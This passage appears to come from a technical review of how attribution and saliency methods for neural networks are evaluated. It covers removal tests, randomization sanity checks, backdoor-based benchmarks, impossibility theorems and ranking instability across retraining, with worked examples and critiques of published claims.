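ROAD skips retraining because it hardly changed the rankings with this filling. This cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. ROAD therefore also tests the original network, which can't learn to rely on evidence it never used.

The ranking of methods depended on how the removed pixels were filled in. With a constant colour, smoothed IG ranked last among four versions of IG when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, and best when the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first. With ROAD's filling, it ranked best in both orders, followed by plain IG, the squared version and the variance version. This is nearly the reverse of the ranking that Hooker and colleagues found. The datasets differ, so this doesn't refute their result, but it makes it unsafe to recommend SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad based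 on ROAR alone.

ROAD shares another of ROAR's biases, towards maps made of solid patches. Song and colleagues blurred finished attribution maps, which can't add information about the network, and repeated both tests on three datasets with nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. This alone doesn't prove that the tests are wrong, because averaging neighbouring scores can cancel errors and make a noisy map more accurate.

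Their comparison of two kinds of random removal is stronger evidence. They retrained networks on bird photographs with half of each image removed. Accuracy was 71 per cent when the removed pixels were scattered at random, and 28 per cent when they formed a single randomly placed rectangle. Neither mask depends on the network. Hooker and colleagues had used scattered pixels as their random control, although they noted that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. Random patches of similar size would be a fairer control for those two methods.

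### How often the tests disagree

Tomsett and colleagues applied several removal tests to one small CIFAR-10 classifier, using four attribution methods, an edge detector and all 10,000 test images. When they removed the highest-scoring pixels first, input-times-gradient ranked best with the average colour as the replacement, and a SHAP method ranked best with random colours. When they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, the ranking reversed, with the edge detector among the best and input-times-gradient last.

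They suggest two causes besides redundancy. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, which the test can replace without losing much. Methods with signed scores rank the most negative pixels lowest, so the test removes strong evidence against the class before it removes irrelevant pixels.

The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every image and 0 if the orders agree no better than chance. Values below 0.65 are usually considered unreliable. The highest value they found was 0.48, or 0.37 with the edge detector excluded. A method that scores better on average may therefore give a worse map for a particular image. Tomsett and colleagues stress that their results, from one network on one dataset, show only that such failures can happen.

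*Back to the Baseline* (2025) also argues that the ranking of methods under deletion and insertion depends heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* therefore uses two kinds of replacement, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports averages over black, the mean colour and a blurred image. Averaging is less arbitrary than choosing one replacement, but it can hide the fact that a method outperforms others with black and underperforms them with blur.

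ROAD's two orders sometimes agree completely. In *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026), both gave the same ranking of nine methods on satellite images of burnt land, though several neighbouring methods differed by less than the reported variability. *H-Sets* (2026) tests only one order, on the grounds that both give the same results. That overstates the agreement Rong and colleagues found, since a rank correlation of about 0.6 leaves room for many reversals. They also suggest that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because one method may be good at finding important pixels and another at finding irrelevant ones. In the four-feature example, no way of filling in removed features could make the two orders agree, because the conflict comes from the function and not from unnatural inputs.

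*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* points out that some tests for language models alter each token by an amount that depends on its score, so they destroy more of the text for a method with high scores everywhere than for one with a few high scores. The paper corrects for the expected loss of information, then plots results at different levels of loss to show whether a method finds a compact set of sufficient evidence or covers the evidence broadly.

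### Choosing a test by its use

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the ranking given by either of the others. Their example has four features, each 0 or 1, and an output of 20 when all are present. Adding a feature never lowers the output. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three lists of scores, using single removals for infidelity and the top two features for the other tests:

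| Scores | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different set of scores does best on each test. The scores (12, 3, 2, 1) exactly predict the effect of removing any one feature, but features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, because feature 1 has its effect only when the others are present. Cooperation between features can therefore cause reversals even without redundant copies.

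Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues consider some of these measures too unreliable for real use. Shanklin's group draws a milder conclusion. A list of features can mean either that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and the tests check different claims. Someone who uses a test should therefore justify three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which change in output to count as support for the explanation, and how to combine the results. They should base the justification on the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

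They test this on the notices that American lenders must send to rejected credit applicants, giving the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, measured against an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this reference should be someone who only just qualified, rather than the much stronger profile in the bank's illustration, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short.

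It is harder to decide how to treat features that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value gives 2 to each of the combined factors, so a notice listing the top two reasons would include only the late payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either of the combined factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

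Choosing reasons by the effect of correcting each problem alone would fix this case but fail when two problems are present and either is enough to trigger the penalty. Correcting just one would leave the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which rule, if any, should replace the Shapley ranking.

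## Tests with a known answer, and what theorems rule out

Removal tests don't compare a map with the correct one, because nobody knows what the correct map of a trained network looks like. Researchers can instead change the network or the task so that they know something about the answer in advance. For example, replacing a network's weights with random numbers should change its map. If they train a network on a task where only one part of the image helps, the map should mark that part.

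### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomized the weights of trained image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and computed a new map after each step. For Inception v3 this took 17 steps. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others intact. A map that hardly changes doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so it can't help anyone debug the network.

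The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed and so passed the test. Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The results for IG and input-times-gradient depended on the measure. In one picture, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute scores. For signed scores, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

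The difference arises because IG multiplies each pixel's average gradient by x_i − x′_i. Suppose a fifth of the pixels in a picture of a digit are white, the rest are black, and the baseline is black. IG then gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network. Even if two networks have unrelated gradients, their absolute scores have a rank correlation of about 0.98, because both rank all the white pixels above all the black ones. With signs, the expected correlation is zero, because a white pixel is as likely to rank below the black ones as above them. So the digit is visible because of the factor x_i − x′_i, and only the signs and relative sizes of the scores depend on the network.

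Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the training set. Such a network has not learned the real relation between pictures and classes. Its gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of a normally trained network. The IG maps differed too, mainly in their signs, but the digit was still clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, although they did not test this on people.

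Even an untrained convolutional network can produce an attribution map that looks sensible. In a network with one small filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring ReLUs are active. Inside a uniform area, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the set of active ReLUs changes and the gradient changes with it, so the edge appears in the map.

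### Objections to the randomization test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. A digit is the only thing in its picture, so the correct map of a trained network highlights the digit. A random network may also respond to the digit, because the picture contains nothing else. The two maps then look alike even if the method is perfectly sensitive to the weights. ImageNet photographs, with one centred object each, may have the same problem.

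Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a random network should respond to the wrong things. In one, half of the digits lost their bottom half, and the network had to tell whole digits from cut ones. Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network. On this evidence, the test is no reason to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backpropagation. But they compared only these two methods, and they show example maps without measurements. A method that passes on a specially built task can still be insensitive on ordinary photographs, which most users want explained.

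The measure of similarity causes a different problem. Many versions of the test use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps A and B patch by patch:

SSIM = [(2μ_A·μ_B + C1) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C1)] · [(2σ_AB + C2) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C2)]

Here μ is the mean of a patch, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C1 and C2 are small constants. A low value counts as a good result because it means the map changed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that pure noise therefore scores extremely well. If a method returned fresh random numbers for every network, the covariance would be zero and the second factor would be close to zero. Noisier maps score better, and gradients in ReLU networks are noisy.

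Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should not change completely when the network is randomized from the top, because the lower layers stay intact. If those layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, the patch cannot affect the output, whatever the upper layers do, and a faithful map gives it a score near zero before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose 100 activations in the last intact layer are ten times as large as 100 others, and a unit above sums them all with random normal weights. The weaker group outweighs the stronger one in only about 6 per cent of cases.

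Skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. The maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also barely changed, which was correct because the network's output had barely changed.

These points matter because the randomization test and removal tests rank methods differently. Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring patches in 1,000 ImageNet images and measured how much the outputs of three networks fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, input-times-gradient and IG, which is the reverse of their order in the randomization test. The team, which included several developers of LRP, concedes that blurring patches is also an imperfect test, but the argument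 about noise doesn't depend on that experiment. They recommend using randomization to check whether a method responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that do.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages over noisy samples before comparing the maps, so that noise has less influence on the result. Efficient MPRT measures how much more complex the map becomes once all the weights are random, instead of comparing maps. A method that always returned noise would fail this version, since its maps would be equally complex before and after randomisation.

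The original test is still in use. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists it among the measures of faithfulness. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of vision transformer, finds a low correlation between the maps before and after randomization, and takes this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. This conclusion is too strong, because random noise would also have given a low correlation. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining graph-based models of the Earth system, has a better design, which compares the maps of the trained network and five random networks with the input as well as with each other. The comparison with the input is a useful control for IG because it can show how much of a map is just a copy of the input.

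### Planting the answer

Passing a randomization test shows only that a map depends on the network. To find out whether the map marks the right features, researchers need a task with a known answer.

Yona and Greenfeld built two such tests. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits and trained one network to name what was added and another to name the digit. Both reached 99 per cent accuracy. The pictures were the same for both networks, so a map that depended only on the picture would have to be wrong for at least one of them. In the example maps, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation marked the shape for one network and the digit for the other. When nothing was added, however, it is unclear which pixels a map should mark, because the correct answer is that there is no shape.

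The other task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs. One photograph came from a group of five classes, such as espresso and banana, and the other from a different five, such as baboon and payphone. The network had to name the class from the first group. A fine-tuned ResNet18 did so with about 77 per cent accuracy, and in the examples both methods highlighted only the relevant photograph. They highlighted both photographs when applied to the network before fine-tuning or to a random network.

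This fine-tuning makes the expected answer more credible than in tests that show an ordinary classifier a grid of several images. The classifier in the pointing game of Axiotis and colleagues had not been trained to ignore the other three quarters of the grid, so some of IG's misses may have been faithful to what the classifier used.

A backdoor gives a more precise answer. The person training the classifier teaches it to output a chosen class whenever a trigger, such as a particular patch, appears in the image, so the trigger is the known cause of that output. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses backdoors to compare families of attribution methods and finds that the results depend heavily on settings that many papers leave out.

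Methods based on the plain gradient consistently needed absolute values to do well. This makes sense because a dark pixel in the trigger can support the class but have a negative gradient, since brightening it would spoil the trigger. Methods that integrate gradients, such as IG, depended less on absolute values when the mean pixel value was lower. Integrating methods also located the trigger better when they explained logits, whereas Grad-CAM and its relatives did better with probabilities. A published comparison of two methods may therefore favor one because of whether it used logits or probabilities.

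Redundancy limits all these tests. The designer knows where the trigger patch is, but not which parts of it the network uses. If one corner of the patch is enough, a faithful map may highlight only that corner, and a benchmark that scores maps on how much of the patch they cover will give that map a lower score.

### What the gradient of a logit describes

The backdoor results favour logits for IG, but logits have a weakness that can make a map meaningless. Consider a classifier with two classes:

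S_cat = x1 + 5·x2

S_dog = −x1 + 5·x2

The probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, which is 2·x1, so x2 has no effect on any prediction. Yet the gradient of the cat logit is (1, 5), and IG for the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zero gives the same values, so both methods rank x2 above x1.

The same trick can make any image appear in an attribution map. Choose an image with pixel values m_i and add the function Σ m_i·x_i to every logit. The predictions don't change, but this adds m to the gradient map of every class. Because IG is linear, it also adds m to every IG map, with each m_i multiplied by that pixel's change from the baseline. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, by Srinivas and Fleuret, concludes that a single logit and its gradient mean nothing on their own. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based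 Attribution Methods, What is Best?* makes the similar point that two models that behave identically near one input have the same maps for probabilities but can have very different maps for logits.

The difference between two logits avoids the problem, because anything added to both cancels out. It equals log(P_cat/P_dog), so it depends only on the probabilities, but it doesn't flatten as they approach 0 or 1. In the example, its gradient is (2, 0), which is correct. With many classes, the user has to choose which other class to compare with.

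Logit gradients usually show something recognisable, even though they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a classifier also contains an implicit model of what each class looks like. If the classes are equally common, we can read exp(S_c(x)) as proportional to the density of images x within class c. The gradient of the logit then shows which changes would make the image more typical of the class. In the example, x2 could be fur, which makes an image more typical of both cats and dogs but doesn't help to tell them apart. A map of the cat logit would highlight the fur, and a person would find that convincing.

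To test this, they trained networks with an extra term that pulls the implicit density towards the real distribution of images. The gradient maps became clearer and more explanatory by the measures they used, and worsening the match had the opposite effect. Improving the match lowered the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet on the small images of CIFAR-100 from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent, though the drop was smaller in other settings. So a clear gradient map can be a sign that the network has learned what a class looks like, which differs from how it separates that class from the others.

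Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small changes chosen to fool it, has a similar effect on the maps. Srinivas and Fleuret cite several studies from 2017 to 2019 in which such networks had gradient maps that matched human perception better. Both kinds of training often work by keeping gradients small, and Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture, but did not test, that training the implicit density may have similar outcomes to adversarial training. If, conversely, adversarial training improves the implicit density, the clearer maps of these networks are not in themselves evidence that the gradient marks the features that decide between classes.

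### A theorem about guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers people who use attributions to predict how a model would respond to a change. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help, or a developer may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

Four functions of a single feature show why this can fail. The input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0, so completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0):

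| Model | From 0 to 0.5 | From 0.5 upwards | Score at x = 1 | Effect of raising x a little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 4x | 3 − 2x | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 2x | 1 | 1 | No change |
| D | 3 − 5x | x | −2 | Output rises |

Models A, B and C have the same score but respond in three different ways. A and D are identical from 0.5 upwards, yet their scores have opposite signs, because the score also depends on how the model behaves near the baseline.

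Suppose a user sees a score of 1 and has to decide whether the model is A or B. Whatever rule they follow, they answer "A" with some probability q, so they are right with probability q if the model is A and 1 − q if it is B. These two probabilities add up to 1, just as they would if the user ignored the score and tossed a coin.

By the theorem, this can happen for any two local behaviours a user might want to tell apart. It holds for every method that is complete and linear. Here "linear" means only that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone, which is a weaker condition than the Linearity axiom. SHAP and IG both qualify. Guided IG violates the full axiom but still qualifies, because the path makes no difference to the scores for such sums, so choosing a better path does not avoid the problem.

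The result depends on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user cares about. Second, the class of possible models includes functions that follow any behaviour of interest inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Moderately sized ReLU networks meet the second assumption. Linear models don't, and for them an attribution does reveal how the output responds to the feature.

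Bilodeau and colleagues proved that methods with completeness and linearity give no guarantee about local behaviour. Recent papers have misreported this result. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but IG has both. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

Bilodeau and colleagues mention a clinical study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a trial's eligibility criteria had no effect on the outcome. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because it needs a feature with more than a few possible values and a criterion is either in force or not. The inference is still unsafe. For x1 − 2·x1·x2 at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley value of x1 is zero, because x1 raises the output by 1 if it is added before x2 and lowers it by 1 if it is added after.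 Yet removing x1 changes the output from −1 to 0.

### How often attributions mislead in practice

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might never produce a model like B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how often a score has the wrong sign on average. For models of the form a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, they state that the score's sign disagrees with the slope's in 25 to 50 per cent of cases. This requires a condition they leave out, such as that the baseline values average zero. For n = 2, the sign is wrong 31 per cent of the time if the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, but only 2 per cent of the time if the baseline is always 0.8, which is close to the input.

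Their experiments used five tables and three collections of small images, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction and recorded the output. Then they tested how well the attributions predicted whether an increase was better than a decrease and whether the feature had an unusually large effect. SHAP and IG were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

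Part of IG's failure comes from one of its two baselines, zero, which was the average of each column after rescaling. Suppose a linear model adds 0.5 times an applicant's income to the score, and the applicant's income is one unit below average. IG attributes −0.5 to income, which is its correct contribution relative to the average applicant. But a higher income would raise the score, so it would be wrong to read the negative sign as meaning that a lower income would help. With each column's minimum as the baseline, the change from baseline to input can't be negative, so this error disappears in a linear model. IG generally did better with that baseline, but often still not much better than guessing.

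The image test was also very hard. It evaluated attributions for single pixels, which have little effect on their own, so it is weaker evidence about maps used to find whole regions. But on the question of what to change, the results agree with the theorem and show that the problem extends to networks trained in the ordinary way.

### Asking the model directly

If a model has a derivative at the input, its gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change to that input. How small the change must be depends on the model, because a function can be flat at the input and steep a short distance away. Bilodeau and colleagues leave this qualification out of their formal statement.

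For larger changes, the user can make them and run the model. Suppose the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input, and the user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can ever move the output by ε. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n runs are enough to detect such an effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

and without false alarms. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give 92 per cent. The number grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For the ten pixels of a small watermark they put it at roughly 20,000 runs, and it would be higher for networks with a larger L, which is usually unknown.

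People also seem to do better with such direct evidence. In Shitole and colleagues' study, graphs showing the results of running the model on changed inputs helped the students, while heat maps did not.

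## Stability under changes of input, settings and training run

Even a map that passes these tests is of limited use if it changes whenever someone stores the input differently, picks another random seed or retrains the model. Researchers compare the maps before and after such a change in three ways. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that both maps have in common. Rank correlation measures how similarly the two maps order all the features. The third measure is the distance between the scores themselves, usually the Euclidean distance.

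These measures can disagree. Suppose the scores of two features change from (0.02, 0.01) to (0.01, 0.02). The order reverses, and the distance between the two maps is 63 per cent of the original map's size. If a method adds 1 to every score, the order still reverses, but the distance is only 1 per cent of the original map's size.

### Changes to the input

Some changes affect only how a computer stores the input. Take f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x2 at (1, 3), where the output is 5. Now add 10 to every stored value of x1 and let the network subtract it again in its first layer:

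g(z1, z2) = 2·(z1 − 10) + z2

At (11, 3), g also returns 5, and the two networks agree on every other example too. Kindermans and colleagues used constant shifts of this kind to test attribution methods. The gradient passes because it is (2, 1) for both networks. Input-times-gradient gives (2, 3) for the first network and (22, 3) for the second. IG with a zero baseline gives the same results, but if the baseline moves to (10, 0) with the data, IG gives (2, 3) for the second network too. The difference therefore comes from treating zero as "absent" after its meaning has changed. On images, a shift that differs from pixel to pixel can form a picture of its own, which then appears in the input-times-gradient map.

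Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) searched for changes to the image that are too small for a person to notice and keep the predicted class the same, but alter the attribution map as much as possible. One version of their attack pushes the highest-scoring pixels out of the top group, and another moves the map's centre of mass. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, used the first version on IG with flower photographs. In three sample pictures, the overlap between the top 1,000 pixels before and after the attack ranged from 0.04 to 0.45.

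Such attacks succeed where the function curves sharply. Over a step of length δ, the gradient changes by at most K·δ, where K is the greatest curvature along the step (the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives). For example, between x = 0 and x = 0.00314, the function x + 0.01·sin(1000x) rises by only 0.003, but its slope falls from 11 to −9.

Kamath and colleagues quote this bound from a 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues, but they measure the curvature only at the starting point, which is not enough. In a ReLU network the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the quoted formula would imply that the gradient never changes, but the gradient jumps at every border between linear regions.

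Curvature affects IG less than it affects the gradient. When the input moves by δ, a point at position α on the line from the baseline moves by α·δ. The average gradient along the line therefore changes by at most K·δ/2, where K is now the greatest curvature between the old line and the new one. The factor x_i − x′_i also changes, by at most δ.

Kamath and colleagues argue that top-k overlap overstates the damage, because it counts credit as lost even if it has only moved to the next pixel. Their alternative counts a top pixel as preserved if a top pixel of the other map lies within the 3-by-3 block around it. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with k = 100, this raised the measured agreement of IG's maps from near 40 to above 90 per cent.

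That is a fair objection, but the looser measure also raises the agreement expected by chance. If two maps of a 784-pixel MNIST picture each had 100 top pixels scattered at random, about 13 per cent of one map's top pixels would coincide with the other's, and about 69 per cent would coincide or touch. This makes a result of 90 per cent less impressive. The objection is also weaker for photographs. In one flower picture, the overlap was 0.14, and allowing for neighbours raised it to 0.25 or 0.37, depending on which map supplied the blocks, so most of the credit had moved further than one pixel.

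Kamath and colleagues also found that random noise could lower top-k overlap as much as a deliberate attack did. They take this as a sign that the measure is too strict. It could also mean that some maps are fragile even under random noise.

Myana and colleagues used distances in the stability test of their entropy-based method, which also covered SmoothGrad. They recorded the largest distance between the original map and a perturbed one, and the largest relative change, which divides the percentage change in the map by the percentage change in the input. Lower values mean greater stability:

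| Network | Largest distance, IG | Largest distance, SmoothGrad | Relative change, IG | Relative change, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.687 | 0.139 | 30.3 | 102.3 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.902 | 0.113 | 23.1 | 24.1 |
| ViT-Base | 0.468 | 0.045 | 20.6 | 12.5 |
| EVA-02 | 0.656 | 0.044 | 134.2 | 16.8 |

SmoothGrad was more stable than IG on all six networks in the ImageNet test when stability was measured by distance. When measured by relative change, it was more stable on four and less stable on ResNet101 and MobileNetV4. Dividing all of a method's scores by ten would cut its distances to a tenth without making the map any more stable, so distances alone can't show which of two methods with different scales is more stable.

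Developers can also try to train a network whose attribution maps change less. Kamath and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks had more robust attributions on small datasets but not on larger ones. Other teams add a training penalty for changes in IG scores under small perturbations. Both approaches produce a different model, so neither helps to explain one already in use. Model owners can also deliberately build a model that misleads explanation methods, which is a reason to audit explanations.

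### Changes to the settings

A user who explains the same prediction twice with different settings can get two different rankings. Sometimes one of them is simply wrong. Consider

f(x) = 1 − exp(−5·x1) + 0.3·x2

at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero. The table gives the IG scores when each step uses the gradient at its far end:

| Steps | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
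| 2 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Exact | 0.99 | 0.30 |

With one or two steps, x2 wrongly ranks first. The completeness gap reveals the error, since the two-step scores add up to 0.52 while the output changes by 1.29. But more steps don't always change the ranking. For x1²·x2, one step makes both scores three times too large but ranks them correctly, so top-k overlap and rank correlation would not reveal the numerical error.

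SmoothGrad's noise level has no single correct value. For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) + 0.1·x2 at x1 = 2, SmoothGrad gives x2 a score of 0.1 at every noise level. The score of x1 grows with the noise and overtakes that of x2 at a standard deviation of about 0.78. Each ranking is exact for the function blurred at that noise level, so taking more samples would not make the rankings agree. Changing the baseline also changes the quantity being measured.

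The random seed matters when a method draws samples. Suppose the exact SmoothGrad scores have variance t across the pixels, and a single noisy gradient adds independent errors with variance v. Two runs of N samples each, with different seeds, then have a correlation of about

t / (t + v/N)

If v is 25 times t, the correlation between two runs is 0.67 with 50 samples per run and 0.89 with 200. A user can measure this correlation without knowing t or v by running the method twice with different seeds.

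Caraker and colleagues tested the stability of feature rankings from KernelSHAP, which replaces absent features with values from randomly drawn rows of the data. They ran it 20 times on one small neural network that diagnoses breast cancer from 30 measurements, drawing different rows each time. They counted a pair of features as unstable if its order flipped more than 10 per cent of the time. Of the 435 pairs, 47 were unstable with 50 rows per run and 18 with 200 rows. Since the network never changed, all of this instability came from the explanation method.

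### Why retraining changes the ranking

Training rewards accurate predictions, and correlated features let a network reach nearly the same predictions in different ways. Suppose x1 and x2 each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. One model predicts 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, and another predicts x1. Their predictions differ by 0.5·(x1 − x2), and the mean square of this difference is

0.5·(1 − ρ)

At ρ = 0.98 that is 0.01, about 1 per cent of the variance of the predictions. A third model that predicts x2 is just as close to the first. The three would be hard to distinguish on a test set, but IG splits the credit between the two features in the first model and gives it all to a single feature in each of the others. Caraker and colleagues describe this as a ridge in the training loss, along which importance moves from one feature to the other with almost no increase in the loss.

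The starting weights, the order of the examples or a random choice of rows can determine where on the ridge a training run ends. Boosted decision trees amplify small differences because each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on x1, it removes much of the signal that x1 shares with x2, so later trees gain less from splitting on x2.

### The impossibility theorem

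Independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads turned this observation into a theorem in 2026. It concerns rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, such as their mean absolute SHAP score over a dataset. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j is more important in that model. It is stable if it is the same for every model that training can produce. It is complete if, for any two features, it places one above the other. IG's completeness is a different property, which concerns the sum of the scores.

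Suppose training can produce a model A in which feature j is more important than feature k, and a model B in which k is more important than j. A complete ranking must place one of these features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. Whichever order it uses, the ranking is unfaithful to one of the models. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

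The proof is correct, and its authors also checked it with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The only difficulty is the assumption that training produces both kinds of model. For that, the features must be about equally important as well as strongly correlated. The subtitle's claim that no ranking is faithful, stable and complete "under collinearity" (strong correlation between features) omits the condition of similar importance. If the gap in importance between two features is normally distributed across training runs, with mean Δ and standard deviation s, a run reverses their usual order with probability Φ(−Δ/s), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This probability is 50 per cent when Δ is zero, 16 per cent when Δ equals s and 2 per cent when Δ is twice s.

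In one of the paper's datasets, of 32,581 loans from Lending Club, the borrower's age and the length of the credit history had a correlation of 0.86. Age was about three times as important, and the two features never changed order in the ranking.

The theorem also sets a demanding standard, because a single ranking has to describe models that really do differ. A hospital that uses one model can have a faithful and complete ranking for it, if the ranking doesn't need to stay the same after retraining. Someone who needs a stable ranking can give up completeness and report ties, as in the paper's method of averaging over training runs.

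### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on the breast-cancer data with XGBoost, a program for boosted trees. Two measurements of the cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", had a correlation of 0.98 and swapped order of importance in 48 per cent of pairs of runs. Two other measurements had a correlation of 0.82 but differed more in importance, and they swapped order in only 2 per cent of pairs.

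Of the 435 pairs, 162 were unstable, but each model also had its own test set, so some of the changes came from comparing different patients. With a fixed test set, the number fell to 102.

Their survey covered 77 public datasets, with 20 XGBoost models for each. They counted a dataset as unstable if more than 10 per cent of its models ranked at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in the opposite order from the majority. By this rule, 52 datasets (68 per cent) were unstable. The share was 35 per cent among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent among those with 20 or more.

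They call 68 per cent a conservative lower bound, because 20 models often fail to reveal an unstable pair. If the minority order has a true probability of 10 per cent, at least three of the 20 models show it only 32 per cent of the time. (The paper elsewhere gives this figure as about 60 per cent, which its own table assigns to a probability of 15 per cent.)

The rule is also likely to classify some stable datasets as unstable, because a single pair is enough. A pair whose minority order has a probability of 5 per cent passes the threshold by chance 7.5 per cent of the time. With 20 such independent pairs, the chance that at least one passes is 79 per cent. This may explain part of the increase with the number of features. The rule also treats a swap between two unimportant features the same as a swap at the top of the list.

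Most of the paper's evidence concerns boosted trees and SHAP scores. Its neural-network experiment trained 20 small networks on the breast-cancer data and explained them with KernelSHAP, not IG. Of the 435 feature pairs, 380 (87 per cent) were unstable. The earlier check with a single network found at most 47 unstable pairs, so sampling noise can't account for most of the instability. The experiment is good evidence that retraining neural networks can reorder features, but it didn't measure how often the order flips in gradient-based maps.

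Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models on them. For 43 per cent of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason for rejection depended on which model the lender used.

*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026) found much more stable rankings. The study used XGBoost to predict whether school pupils on a tutoring platform would answer the next question correctly. The 13 features included several correlated pairs, one with a correlation of 0.92. The feature rankings had correlations between 0.989 and 1 across different samples of pupils, random seeds and two ways of computing SHAP scores.

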